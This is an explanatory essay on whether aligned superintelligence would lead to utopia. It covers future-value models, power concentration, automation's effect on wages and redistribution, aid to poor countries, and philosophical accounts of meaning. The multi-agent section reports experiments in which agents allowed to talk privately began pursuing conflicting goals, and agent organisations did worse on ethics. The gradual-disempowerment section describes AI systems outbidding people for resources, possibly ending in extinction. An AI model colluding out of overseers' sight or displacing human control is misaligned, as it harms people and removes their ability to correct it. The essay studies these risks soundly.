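| Weak utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the universe with glorious human civilisations where far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Less good than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
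| Unconscious meh | Equally middling, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

He then gave rough, off-the-cuff odds for four scenarios.

- **Humans aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want.** The chance of a strong utopia rounds to 100 per cent.
- **Humans build misaligned superintelligence.** There is a 90 per cent chance of a universe with little conscious experience, and a 10 per cent chance of one that is good on balance.
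- **Humans never build superintelligence.** There is a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually take over, a 30 per cent chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20 per cent chance that humans stay in control.
- **Aliens who have aligned their own superintelligence take over.** Soares thought they might well do much worse than unaided humans, but that they would probably do much better than humanity's current approach to AI.

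Soares thinks humanity needs superintelligence to reach the best futures, but that building it with anything like today's methods would destroy those futures. He accepts that a good future follows if alignment succeeds, but rejects the overall utopian case.

His 100 per cent is less bold than it looks, because the scenario supposes that people have solved all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. On a natural reading, this includes deciding whose wishes count and stopping anyone from aiming the AI at something else, which leaves little that could go wrong.

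His figure therefore doesn't apply to AI that simply does its tasks well. Such AI would leave its users to deal with the largest problems, including war, animal suffering, the treatment of digital minds that might have feelings, and the danger from other people's AI. If a company publishes a well-behaved model for anyone to download, a buyer or a criminal can retrain it to misbehave. Obedient AI would help people solve such problems if they wanted to, but it would also help those who make them worse.

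Soares's partial answer is to take alignment in two stages. People would first align AI well enough to do one limited job, stopping the spread of dangerous AI. They would then have time to work out what they really want. This makes the first technical problem easier, but it requires whoever controls the AI during that time to give up control afterward.

### Is the best future a small target?

Good intentions might not be enough either, if people can't recognise the best futures. MacAskill (2025) argues this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them written with Moorhouse. One of these, *No Easy Eutopia*, defines the best feasible future as one where things go better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways they could go. A "eutopia" is at least 90 per cent as good as that, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50 per cent as good. Here, a future is 50 per cent as good as the best one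 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and human extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few futures are even mostly great unless people deliberately aim for the best. They test this idea on what they call common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere, and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In this future, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

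Most people would probably call a society without scarcity or disease close to ideal, but it could still miss most of the value available. It would be tiny compared with a civilisation spread across many galaxies, which matters a great deal if more happy lives make a better world. Its citizens might also own vast numbers of digital minds and give them much poorer lives than they could have had. If the citizens gave those minds the vote instead, the minds might soon outnumber them and end whatever was valuable about human ways of life. In choices like this, there is often no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

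One flaw can greatly reduce the value of a future if that value is the product of the qualities that matter rather than their sum. Suppose a future scores between 0 and 1 on each of six qualities, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. A world of happy, free but identical clones might score this way because it lacks diversity.

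MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a toy model in which a future's value is the product of five factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the others are. The average factor is 0.5, so the average future has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 per cent of the others has a value of about 0.48. The average future is about 7 per cent as good as that one, and fewer than 2 in 100 futures are at least half as good.

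These low numbers assume that the five scores are multiplied together and that they vary independently. If the value of a future were the average of its scores instead, a typical future would achieve half of the maximum. The scores would also tend to be high together if a society wise enough to get one factor right usually got the others right. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. Real societies probably fall between independence and this extreme, since the same habits of debate and self-correction help with many problems.

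To compare priorities, MacAskill supposes that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, but that the future it then gets will be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. The figures are illustrative, though he says they are close to his own views. If they are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. MacAskill is much less sure that anyone can improve surviving futures in this way, and considers that doubt the strongest argument against his approach.

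The argument also implies that eutopia is so much better than common-sense utopia that a 60 per cent chance of eutopia, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, is better than a certain common-sense utopia. Many people will find this hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that calling such a gamble better doesn't mean anyone should take it.

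A future far short of the best possible one could still be free of poverty and disease, as common-sense utopia is. It would count as a pure utopia only if it contained no grave, lasting harm. A civilisation that never leaves the solar system could qualify, because staying small doesn't harm anyone, but one that kept billions of conscious digital servants in misery could not. People who judge a future by how its inhabitants live can therefore accept much of *No Easy Eutopia* and still expect a pure utopia.

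### Whether people would find the target anyway

Even if few possible futures are good, people are more likely to reach one if they aim for it well. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers found one. People might similarly come to agree on what is valuable and build it.

Some evidence suggests that a good future would follow if alignment succeeds. People with very different worldviews already want health, wealth and freedom, and attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved over the past few centuries. Many moral disputes are really about facts, which superintelligent advisers could help settle.

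In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on wanting them while disagreeing about what to use them for. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they may end up far apart. People might also ignore superb moral advice, or ask only for advice that fits what they already believe.

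Trade is more promising, because it doesn't require people to agree on what is good. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a bargain like this is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

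Bargains are harder between people who want the same things for incompatible purposes, like two groups that agree that worship is important but disagree about which god to worship. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers hand over some of their wealth, and might sometimes carry out the threat. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats would outweigh everything good that people did with the rest.

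MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent because of arguments about agreement and trade, and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. The estimate is a rough guide at best, since a few new arguments changed it so much.

### If a few people seize power

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, strike or desert. AI that followed its owner's instructions could do all of these jobs without refusing. If better alignment means more reliable obedience, it can therefore increase the danger of dictatorship, since a would-be dictator couldn't trust an army of machines with goals of their own.

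Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup. This might work well against ordinary customers, but less well against a company's leaders or a government that could order the training changed. It would also mean aligning AI with a law or constitution instead of with whoever gives the orders.

A more hopeful answer is that abundance would ease conflict, because people who have plenty have less to fight over. Even a selfish ruler could afford to be generous. If world output rose a hundredfold and the ruler kept 90 per cent of it, everyone else would still share ten times today's output. A surprising number of people who read drafts of MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay went further, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes a future valuable and bringing it about.

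Being able to afford generosity doesn't make people generous, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Rulers also want some positional goods, such as being obeyed or having a larger monument than a rival, which no amount of production can give to everyone. And if only a few people have power, fewer moral views will be represented when they bargain.

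Abundance lowers the chance of a dictatorship in which people starve, but does much less to prevent one in which they are well fed. If permanent subjection is a grave harm, such a dictatorship is not a pure utopia, even if its subjects are healthy.

### If people lose influence gradually

People could also lose control without a coup or a machine rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

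If AI does most of the work, both protections weaken. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to faster firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. These losses also reinforce each other, because companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

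Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may even become richer, but machines direct a growing share of the economy towards purposes that mean nothing to humans. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy. This could end in human extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough.

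Relative disempowerment could look like a utopia for decades. The danger is that people would depend for their comfort on systems that they could no longer correct and that could run without them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow them down. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing are likely to organise against it. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote in *War and Technology* (2016) that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

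Jedlička does not promise a good future. He thinks society could change abruptly before superintelligence exists, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of being replaced could lead to serious conflict before AI has replaced many people.

The objection is strongest for the early years, when a strike still hurts an employer and a government still depends on income tax. It weakens as AI takes over more of the work, so much depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, since each attempt to protect them in one part of society would meet pressure from the other parts. No society has yet had to protect people whose work it didn't need, so there is little precedent to go on.

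If alignment means obedience to designers or owners, gradual disempowerment is a serious objection to the claim that a good future follows from successful alignment. The objection has little force in the ideal case, where AI pursues what humanity would want on reflection, because such AI would help people keep their influence, assuming they would want to keep it.

### If aligned systems do harm together

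AI systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, just as careful drivers can still end up in a traffic jam. Großmann says that alignment can fail to "compose" in this way, and reviews several experiments that suggest this happens.

De Marzo and colleagues studied AI agents that each had a default opinion, and counted an agent as aligned if it kept that opinion. Pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built on models whose developer had trained them to follow written ethical principles. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethics. Nakamura and colleagues let agents with a shared goal talk in private, and some began to pursue conflicting goals without being told to collude.

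AI can also cause trouble through the institutions around it. A public agency may be able to keep up with comments on a proposed rule because writing them takes time and only a few hundred arrive. If AI lets people write comments with almost no effort, thousands of them can overwhelm the agency, even if each one is reasonable. Predictive policing software can send officers to an area where they record more crime, which leads the software to send even more officers.

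The experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the harm may have come from ordinary flaws in each agent. The harms so far are also far from severe enough to prevent a utopia. An agency flooded with comments can limit their number, and developers can test groups of agents as well as single ones.

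One could also object that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad side effect. Großmann replies that nobody can reliably tell in advance which effects will grow into catastrophes. That is a good reason to monitor AI systems after release and correct problems early, but not to think that problems will usually go uncorrected.

### How the conditions combine

Suppose that developers succeed in making AI obey its operators. A pure utopia might then depend on five further conditions:

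1. No small group seizes power.
2. People keep their influence over the economy and government.
3. AI systems don't do grave harm together.
4. AI makes goods cheap and cures most diseases.
5. The goods and cures reach nearly everyone.

Suppose also that each of the five conditions is 80 per cent likely if all the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone can therefore be optimistic about every step and still think a utopia is less likely than not.

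The calculation is valid only because each 80 per cent already takes the earlier conditions into account. If someone instead judged each condition separately and gave it an 80 per cent chance, the chance of a utopia could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if all five conditions always failed together, and zero if no two ever did, because the five 20 per cent chances of failure would add up to 100 per cent. Multiplying would give the right answer if the conditions were independent, but they are probably linked. Honest courts and a free press, for example, make it harder to seize power and easier for citizens to demand a share of the gains.

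A made-up example shows how much the link can matter. Say there is a 75 per cent chance that the world has good institutions. With them, each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and without them only 35 per cent. Apart from this shared cause, the conditions are independent. Each is still 80 per cent likely overall, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But the chance that all five hold is

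0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58,

or 58 per cent instead of 33. Each success is evidence that the institutions are good, so it makes the next success more likely. Once the first condition holds, the chance of the second rises from 80 to 88 per cent.

The number of conditions also affects the estimate. Ten conditions at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of only 11 per cent, so a person can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and failing to raise the probabilities of later steps once earlier ones are met. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that most had four to seven premises, with a median of five.

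But premises don't always form a single chain. Koçak and colleagues found that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had three separate arguments that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, so his conclusion could survive if one of them failed. There may also be several routes to a utopia, since a dictatorship can fall and a country can restore lost rights. A calculation that leaves out such recoveries underestimates the chance of a utopia, just as multiplying the probabilities of the steps on one path to catastrophe underestimates the chance of catastrophe if there are other paths.

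## Who would own and receive the gains

An economy can produce enough goods and cures for everyone without everyone receiving them. The world already grows enough food for everybody, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry, mostly because they can't afford it. Most families get their share of what an economy produces by working. If machines do the work instead, the income goes to whoever owns the machines and the land, energy and computing power they use.

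Economists have worried for two centuries that workers might not share in the gains from machines. David Ricardo first thought machinery would benefit everyone, but as Paul Krugman recounts, by 1821 he had decided that replacing labour with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". British wages rose a great deal over the long run because mills and railways still needed people to run them, but an economy run by advanced AI might not need people.

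### How wages can fall while output rises

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 and the labour share is 50 per cent, so workers earn 50. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while the labour share falls to 2 per cent. Workers' income falls from 50 to 20, while owners' income rises from 50 to 980. At that level of output, total wages fall only if the labour share drops below 5 per cent.

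How a household fares depends on what it owns. In this table the average income today is 100 and everyone earns the same wage:

| Household's wealth | Income today | Income afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | down 60% |
| A tenth of the average | 55 | 118 | 2.1× |
| Average | 100 | 1,000 | 10× |
| Ten times the average | 550 | 9,820 | 18× |

Even a small holding of capital would more than make up for the lost wages if it earned the average return. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025).

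The actual American labour share is close to the example's starting point. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

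The figure is weak evidence about AI. Labour's share was near 58 per cent around 1970, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released. The data-centre boom may have lowered it further by raising chip makers' profits, which can happen without AI replacing any workers. Total pay can also rise while the share falls. If the share slips from 50 to 49.6 per cent while the economy grows by 2 per cent, total pay rises by about 1.2 per cent. The measure also leaves out most self-employed people and counts a chief executive's salary as labour income.

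### Will people still be paid to work?

Whether the labour share could fall as low as 2 per cent depends on how easily machines can replace people. So far, machines have mostly needed people to operate them, so each extra machine earns its owner less than the last, while the people who can operate machines become more valuable. This is why rich people's investment has tended to raise other people's wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

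They think AI and robots will end this pattern, because robots could operate the extra machines. Others put more weight on the past. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, stresses that most estimates of how readily firms swap labour for capital are well below the level at which owners' share of income keeps growing. Both sides accept those estimates but disagree about whether they will still apply. The estimates all describe machines that needed operators, so they are a poor guide to machines that don't. But if people remain essential for even a few important tasks, wages for those tasks could soar, and the labour share might rise.

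People might also keep some work because customers want a person to do it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026) that human involvement is part of the value of some goods and services. He calls these the "relational sector" and expects them to stay scarce because people are scarce. Korinek's slides for the Bank of England list similar cases, including sport, art, religious practice and the oversight of AI.

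This sector would not have to be large. In the tenfold economy, total wages would match today's if people spent 5 per cent of their income on human work, and would be four times as high if they spent 20 per cent. But if a few owners had most of the money, everyone else's pay would depend on how many nurses, waiters and ballet dancers those owners wanted to hire. Much of the spending on human work could also go to a few stars, as it already does in sport and music.

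### How concentrated ownership could become

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when growing wealth lowered returns and raised wages, but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

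Some kinds of wealth would probably gain more than others. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is property, usually the family home, and a cheap house in Kansas City would gain much less than company shares because it contributes nothing to making robots. But share ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into private start-ups, which may grow fastest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

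Income inequality could then settle at around 0.95, or keep growing if the richest continued to save more and earn higher returns. Today a brilliant founder with no inheritance can become richer than the heirs to old fortunes, but that would no longer be possible once AI founded the companies.

The argument is sound given its premises, but it is about relative wealth. In a hugely productive economy, people could be thousands of times poorer than the richest and still have everything they needed. Post-scarcity requires a high minimum income for everyone, which is compatible with extreme inequality. The utopian case therefore depends on someone providing that income to people who own nothing and earn almost nothing.

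### Cheaper goods, universal payments and shares

One answer is that goods will become so cheap that low wages won't matter. This may count the same benefit twice, because economists adjust for prices when they measure growth, so the tenfold rise already includes cheaper goods. A worker whose wage falls to 40 per cent of its old level breaks even only if the things they buy become 60 per cent cheaper relative to everything else. Food and clothing might become that much cheaper, but rent could rise if the very rich want the same land for themselves or their data centres.

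Universal payments are a more direct answer. Musk predicts a "universal high income", enough for a comfortable life and not just a basic one. In the example, the economy is so rich that payments worth 3 per cent of output would replace all the lost wages, and payments worth 11 per cent would give everyone more than today's average income.

Payments could start well before output rose tenfold. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) finds that AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11 per cent of national output once AI was about five or six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared and taxes didn't rise. That income would be about $10,000 a year for each American today. The threshold falls if the government takes a larger share of AI profits.

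Altman has favoured giving people ownership as well as cash. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund, which would distribute the shares and the revenue from a land tax to all adults. If nobody sold, the public would own just over half of each company after 28 years. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and higher taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) objects that OpenAI did not specify who would pay for the fund, that such taxes discourage research and start-ups, and that governments that have underfunded their pension plans shouldn't manage more capital.

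Amodei would start by slowing job losses, for example with tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. If the demand for labour fell permanently, Amodei would add long-term support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Jason Stockwood, a British minister, has also suggested taxing technology companies to fund a basic income, as Fortune (2026) reported. He warned that AI could make "a really small cohort of super-wealthy elites even wealthier".

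The most systematic comparisons of policies come from Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how the public receives AI. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess whether each of eleven policies protects people's welfare, gives citizens real influence, works across different scenarios and is practical. A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level and pays them less as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop at $24,000.

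Such a scheme suits a government that doesn't know how many jobs AI will replace. It costs little if most people keep working, and it expands automatically if they don't. The paper calls this a "least regret" strategy. But the paper's ratings came from an automated system of AI agents, so they are only as reliable as those agents' judgement about economics and politics.

Any plan to tax capital has to deal with owners moving it elsewhere. Today a factory has to be near skilled workers, but one run by robots could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money in the other country, there will be twice as much capital there as in the first after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year, or within a year at 100 per cent. They conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital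 could stop inequality from growing, but admit that getting countries to agree would be very hard. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also finds that a basic income funded by owners of capital would probably need international coordination. It recommends linking the payment to something like total output, so that it keeps up with growth.

Guaranteeing a minimum income is easier than limiting inequality, because a country can tax its land and minerals, which can't be moved abroad. They earn only about 5 per cent of world income, which Trammell and Patel consider too little to contain inequality. But if the economy grew tenfold, 5 per cent of output would equal half of today's output, as much as all wages today. Countries with valuable land could therefore replace the lost wages even if every robot owner moved abroad, so long as they taxed nearly all the income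 from land and minerals.

Owners could also give money away voluntarily. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a world in which the rich keep donating because each expects the others to. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since the donations could stop after one shock or if the donors changed their minds.

### States that no longer need their citizens' work

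A payment is only as secure as the government that makes it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A state funded by taxes on its people's work has good reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, but a state funded by oil can neglect them, and many have. They fear that income from AI would have the same effect everywhere.

Oil states show that this result is common but not inevitable. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund for the whole country. Gulf monarchies such as Qatar pay their citizens generously but don't let them choose the government, and most residents are foreign workers who get none of those payments.

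Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't depend on, especially the elderly. This is evidence that voters and laws can protect people with little economic power. But pensioners live among workers who expect to draw pensions themselves, and nobody has tested the arrangement in a country where hardly anyone works.

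A stronger guarantee would give people more control over the machines. With a basic income, citizens' only power is their vote. A state wealth fund adds a shareholder's power over companies, and shares in people's own names would keep paying even if the company moved abroad. Trammell and Ho even consider giving each citizen a switch that could shut down a piece of equipment, much as a strike does now. They acknowledge that this would be very dangerous if done badly, and raise it mainly to show how far control could go. None of these legal rights would survive if someone prepared to ignore the law seized power, so they have to be in place while governments still need their citizens.

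### The post-growth critique

Some critics think that redistributing the gains afterwards would not be enough. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will serve growth more than people. They point out that billions of people can't meet their essential needs even though humanity already exceeds seven of the nine environmental limits scientists have proposed for the planet. They expect that if AI makes factories more efficient, owners will produce far more rather than use fewer resources.

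O'Neill and colleagues want the economy to aim for providing enough for everyone within environmental limits, instead of growth. They recommend capping resource use, treating AI as common property, and favouring AI tools that people direct over agents that act by themselves. If AI caused mass unemployment, they would add a wealth tax and a basic income.

They are right that severe want can exist even when there is plenty in total, as it does now. Their case against growth itself is weaker. Countries that escaped mass poverty, such as South Korea and China, did it mainly by growing, and sharing is politically easier when nobody has to become poorer. Greater efficiency doesn't always lead to more pollution, either. Britain has roughly halved greenhouse gas emissions within its territory since 1990, while its economy has grown by well over half. But growth of 30 per cent a year would strain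 the environment far more than any country has had to manage, and a cap on resource use would be one way to limit the damage.

### Could rivals agree to share?

The size of the gains might make sharing easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a smaller share of a far larger total can be worth more than winning a race. Suppose two rival countries each have half of a world economy of 100. If they race, the winner takes 90 per cent, but conflict and haste limit growth to fivefold, so the winner gets 450 and the loser 50. If they cooperate, the economy grows tenfold and each gets 500, so even a country certain to win the race would do better by sharing.

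The bargain looks even better when each country considers that it might lose, or that careless development might be disastrous for both. Extra wealth also matters less to people who already have a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a future with enough for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy, and doubling that wealth would change few lives.

Rivals may still fail to agree. Military security depends on being at least as strong as the other side, and in the example the winner of the race ends up nine times as rich as the loser. A government that cares most about dominance will prefer having 450 to its rival's 50 over both having 500. Once one country is far ahead, nobody can force it to share, so its rival has little reason to trust an earlier promise to do so. Each side may also suspect the other of racing in secret, or overrate its own chance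 of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power are feasible only before AI progress speeds up sharply. While neither side knows who will lead, both have a reason to insure against losing.

### Would the gains reach poor countries?

Most proposals for universal payments would cover one country, usually the United States, and there is no world government that could tax AI companies to pay people in Malawi. In his slides, Korinek calls the global distribution of income the hardest part of the problem.

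In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that leaving poor countries behind would be a "terrible moral failure". He is most hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival. He suggests the goal of making poor countries healthier by then than rich ones are today. AI could plan vaccination campaigns and improve deliveries, and some inventions would be easy to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine given only once.

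He is less confident about incomes. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output is about $2,000 a person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. That is slightly optimistic even at 20 per cent growth. China's output is about $13,000 a person, and Africa's population grows by about 2.5 per cent a year, so it would take about 12 years. At 10 per cent growth, it would take more than 25 years.

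Amodei's precedent for fast growth is East Asia in the late twentieth century, where several economies grew by about 10 per cent a year, largely by putting low-paid workers into export factories. Trammell and Patel expect this strategy to stop working once robots are cheaper, because a country whose main resource is underused labour will then gain little from that labour. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could even reverse the gains that developing countries have already made. Amodei acknowledges that automation is a particular challenge for countries that haven't industrialized. He also doubts that AI can fix corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can invent things, and worries that some people will refuse treatments they distrust.

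The history of HIV drugs is a useful check on his timetable for health. Drug combinations that made HIV a manageable condition rather than a usually fatal one reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed such drugs were taking them. Treatment did not reach half of Africans with HIV until around 2016. Roughly ten million Africans died of AIDS in the first decade of the delay.

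It took 20 years for HIV drugs to reach half the people who needed them, two to four times as long as Amodei expects for AI's health benefits. Three-quarters of that wait came after the price had fallen by more than 95 per cent. Clinics, staff and foreign funding took years to build up, much as they have for tuberculosis. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and Harvard researchers later estimated that his government's delays caused more than 330,000 deaths. A one-dose vaccine would spread faster than pills taken daily for life, but it would still need a government willing to use it.

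If rich countries became ten times richer, they could help poor countries at little cost to themselves. In 2024 they gave about 0.3 per cent of their national income in aid. The same percentage of an income ten times larger would be about $2 trillion a year, enough to nearly double average income in sub-Saharan Africa if all of it went there. Several of the largest donors have cut their aid since then, although their economies have kept growing.

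## Whether a life of plenty and health would be a good one

If the goods and cures arrived and everyone got a fair share, hardly anyone would be hungry or seriously ill, but people would still have to find something to do with their time. Some philosophers worry that machines able to solve every practical problem would also take away most people's purpose in life.

### What would be left to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes two ways people could become redundant. In the first, shallow redundancy, the economy no longer needs anyone's paid work. People can still raise children, train for a marathon or learn Italian, and their effort still makes a difference. Retired people with good pensions already live like this. Bostrom thinks a society could teach its members to enjoy leisure, much as schools now prepare them for jobs.

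In deep redundancy, effort outside work stops making a difference too. A woman who runs to stay fit could take a pill that does the same for her heart and muscles. If she also runs to clear her head, a second pill could do that. A direct change to her brain could teach her Italian overnight, and an AI nanny could be more patient with her children than she is. She can still run, study and read bedtime stories, but she no longer needs to do any of it to get the same results.

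Shallow redundancy requires only advanced AI and good robots. Deep redundancy requires technologies that may never exist, such as safe and precise editing of memories, so a world could be free of scarcity and serious disease for a long time without it. Bostrom concentrates on the deep kind because it is the harder test. He thinks five things could still make life worth living:

| What survives | What it means | An example |
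|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Enjoying life, perhaps far more than anyone can today | Waking up delighted every morning |
| Rich experience | Experiences that are worth having for more than the pleasure in them | Understanding a proof, or being moved by a symphony |
| Activity for its own sake | Doing things without needing a result | Walking in the woods |
| Artificial purpose | Goals that people adopt so as to have something to strive for | Trying to climb a mountain without a drone's help |
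| Ties to other people and traditions | Reasons that come from relationships and history | Keeping a promise to a dead friend |

Only the last two supply a purpose in the ordinary sense. Artificial purposes are fragile because someone who invents a goal can drop it when it becomes hard. Other people can make a goal harder to drop. If a man's daughter wants him to build her a treehouse himself, a perfect treehouse from a robot won't satisfy her. A machine can't keep his promise for him, either. No improvement in technology would remove reasons like these, because a particular person has to do the work. But they depend on other people continuing to care who does it, and someone with few friends would have few such reasons.

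### A life of games

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games could fill a utopia. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by carrying it there and dropping it in. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because there would be no game without them.

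Suits imagined a world in which machines satisfy every material want, nobody has psychological problems and scientists have nothing left to discover. Anything people did there for its own sake, when an easier method existed, would be a game. One character misses building houses and another misses scientific research. Both can do so again, but the carpenter builds a house that a machine could produce instantly, and the scientist works out an answer he could look up. Suits thought a life of such games was the ideal of existence, but he doubted that people would accept it. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people deciding that if their lives are only games, they are hardly worth living.

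Chess offers some evidence that such a life could be good. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player, but the game is more popular than ever. People evidently don't need to be the best at something, or even useful, to care about it. This evidence is limited because today's chess players also have jobs, children and sick parents who need them, and nobody has tried living with nothing more serious than chess to do.

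The example of the scientist is also less reassuring than that of the carpenter. Many people who study cancer want to help patients recover, and they couldn't do that by working on a problem AI had already solved. They would lose a purpose they valued, though for the good reason that cancer could already be cured.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and not just feel as though we had done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

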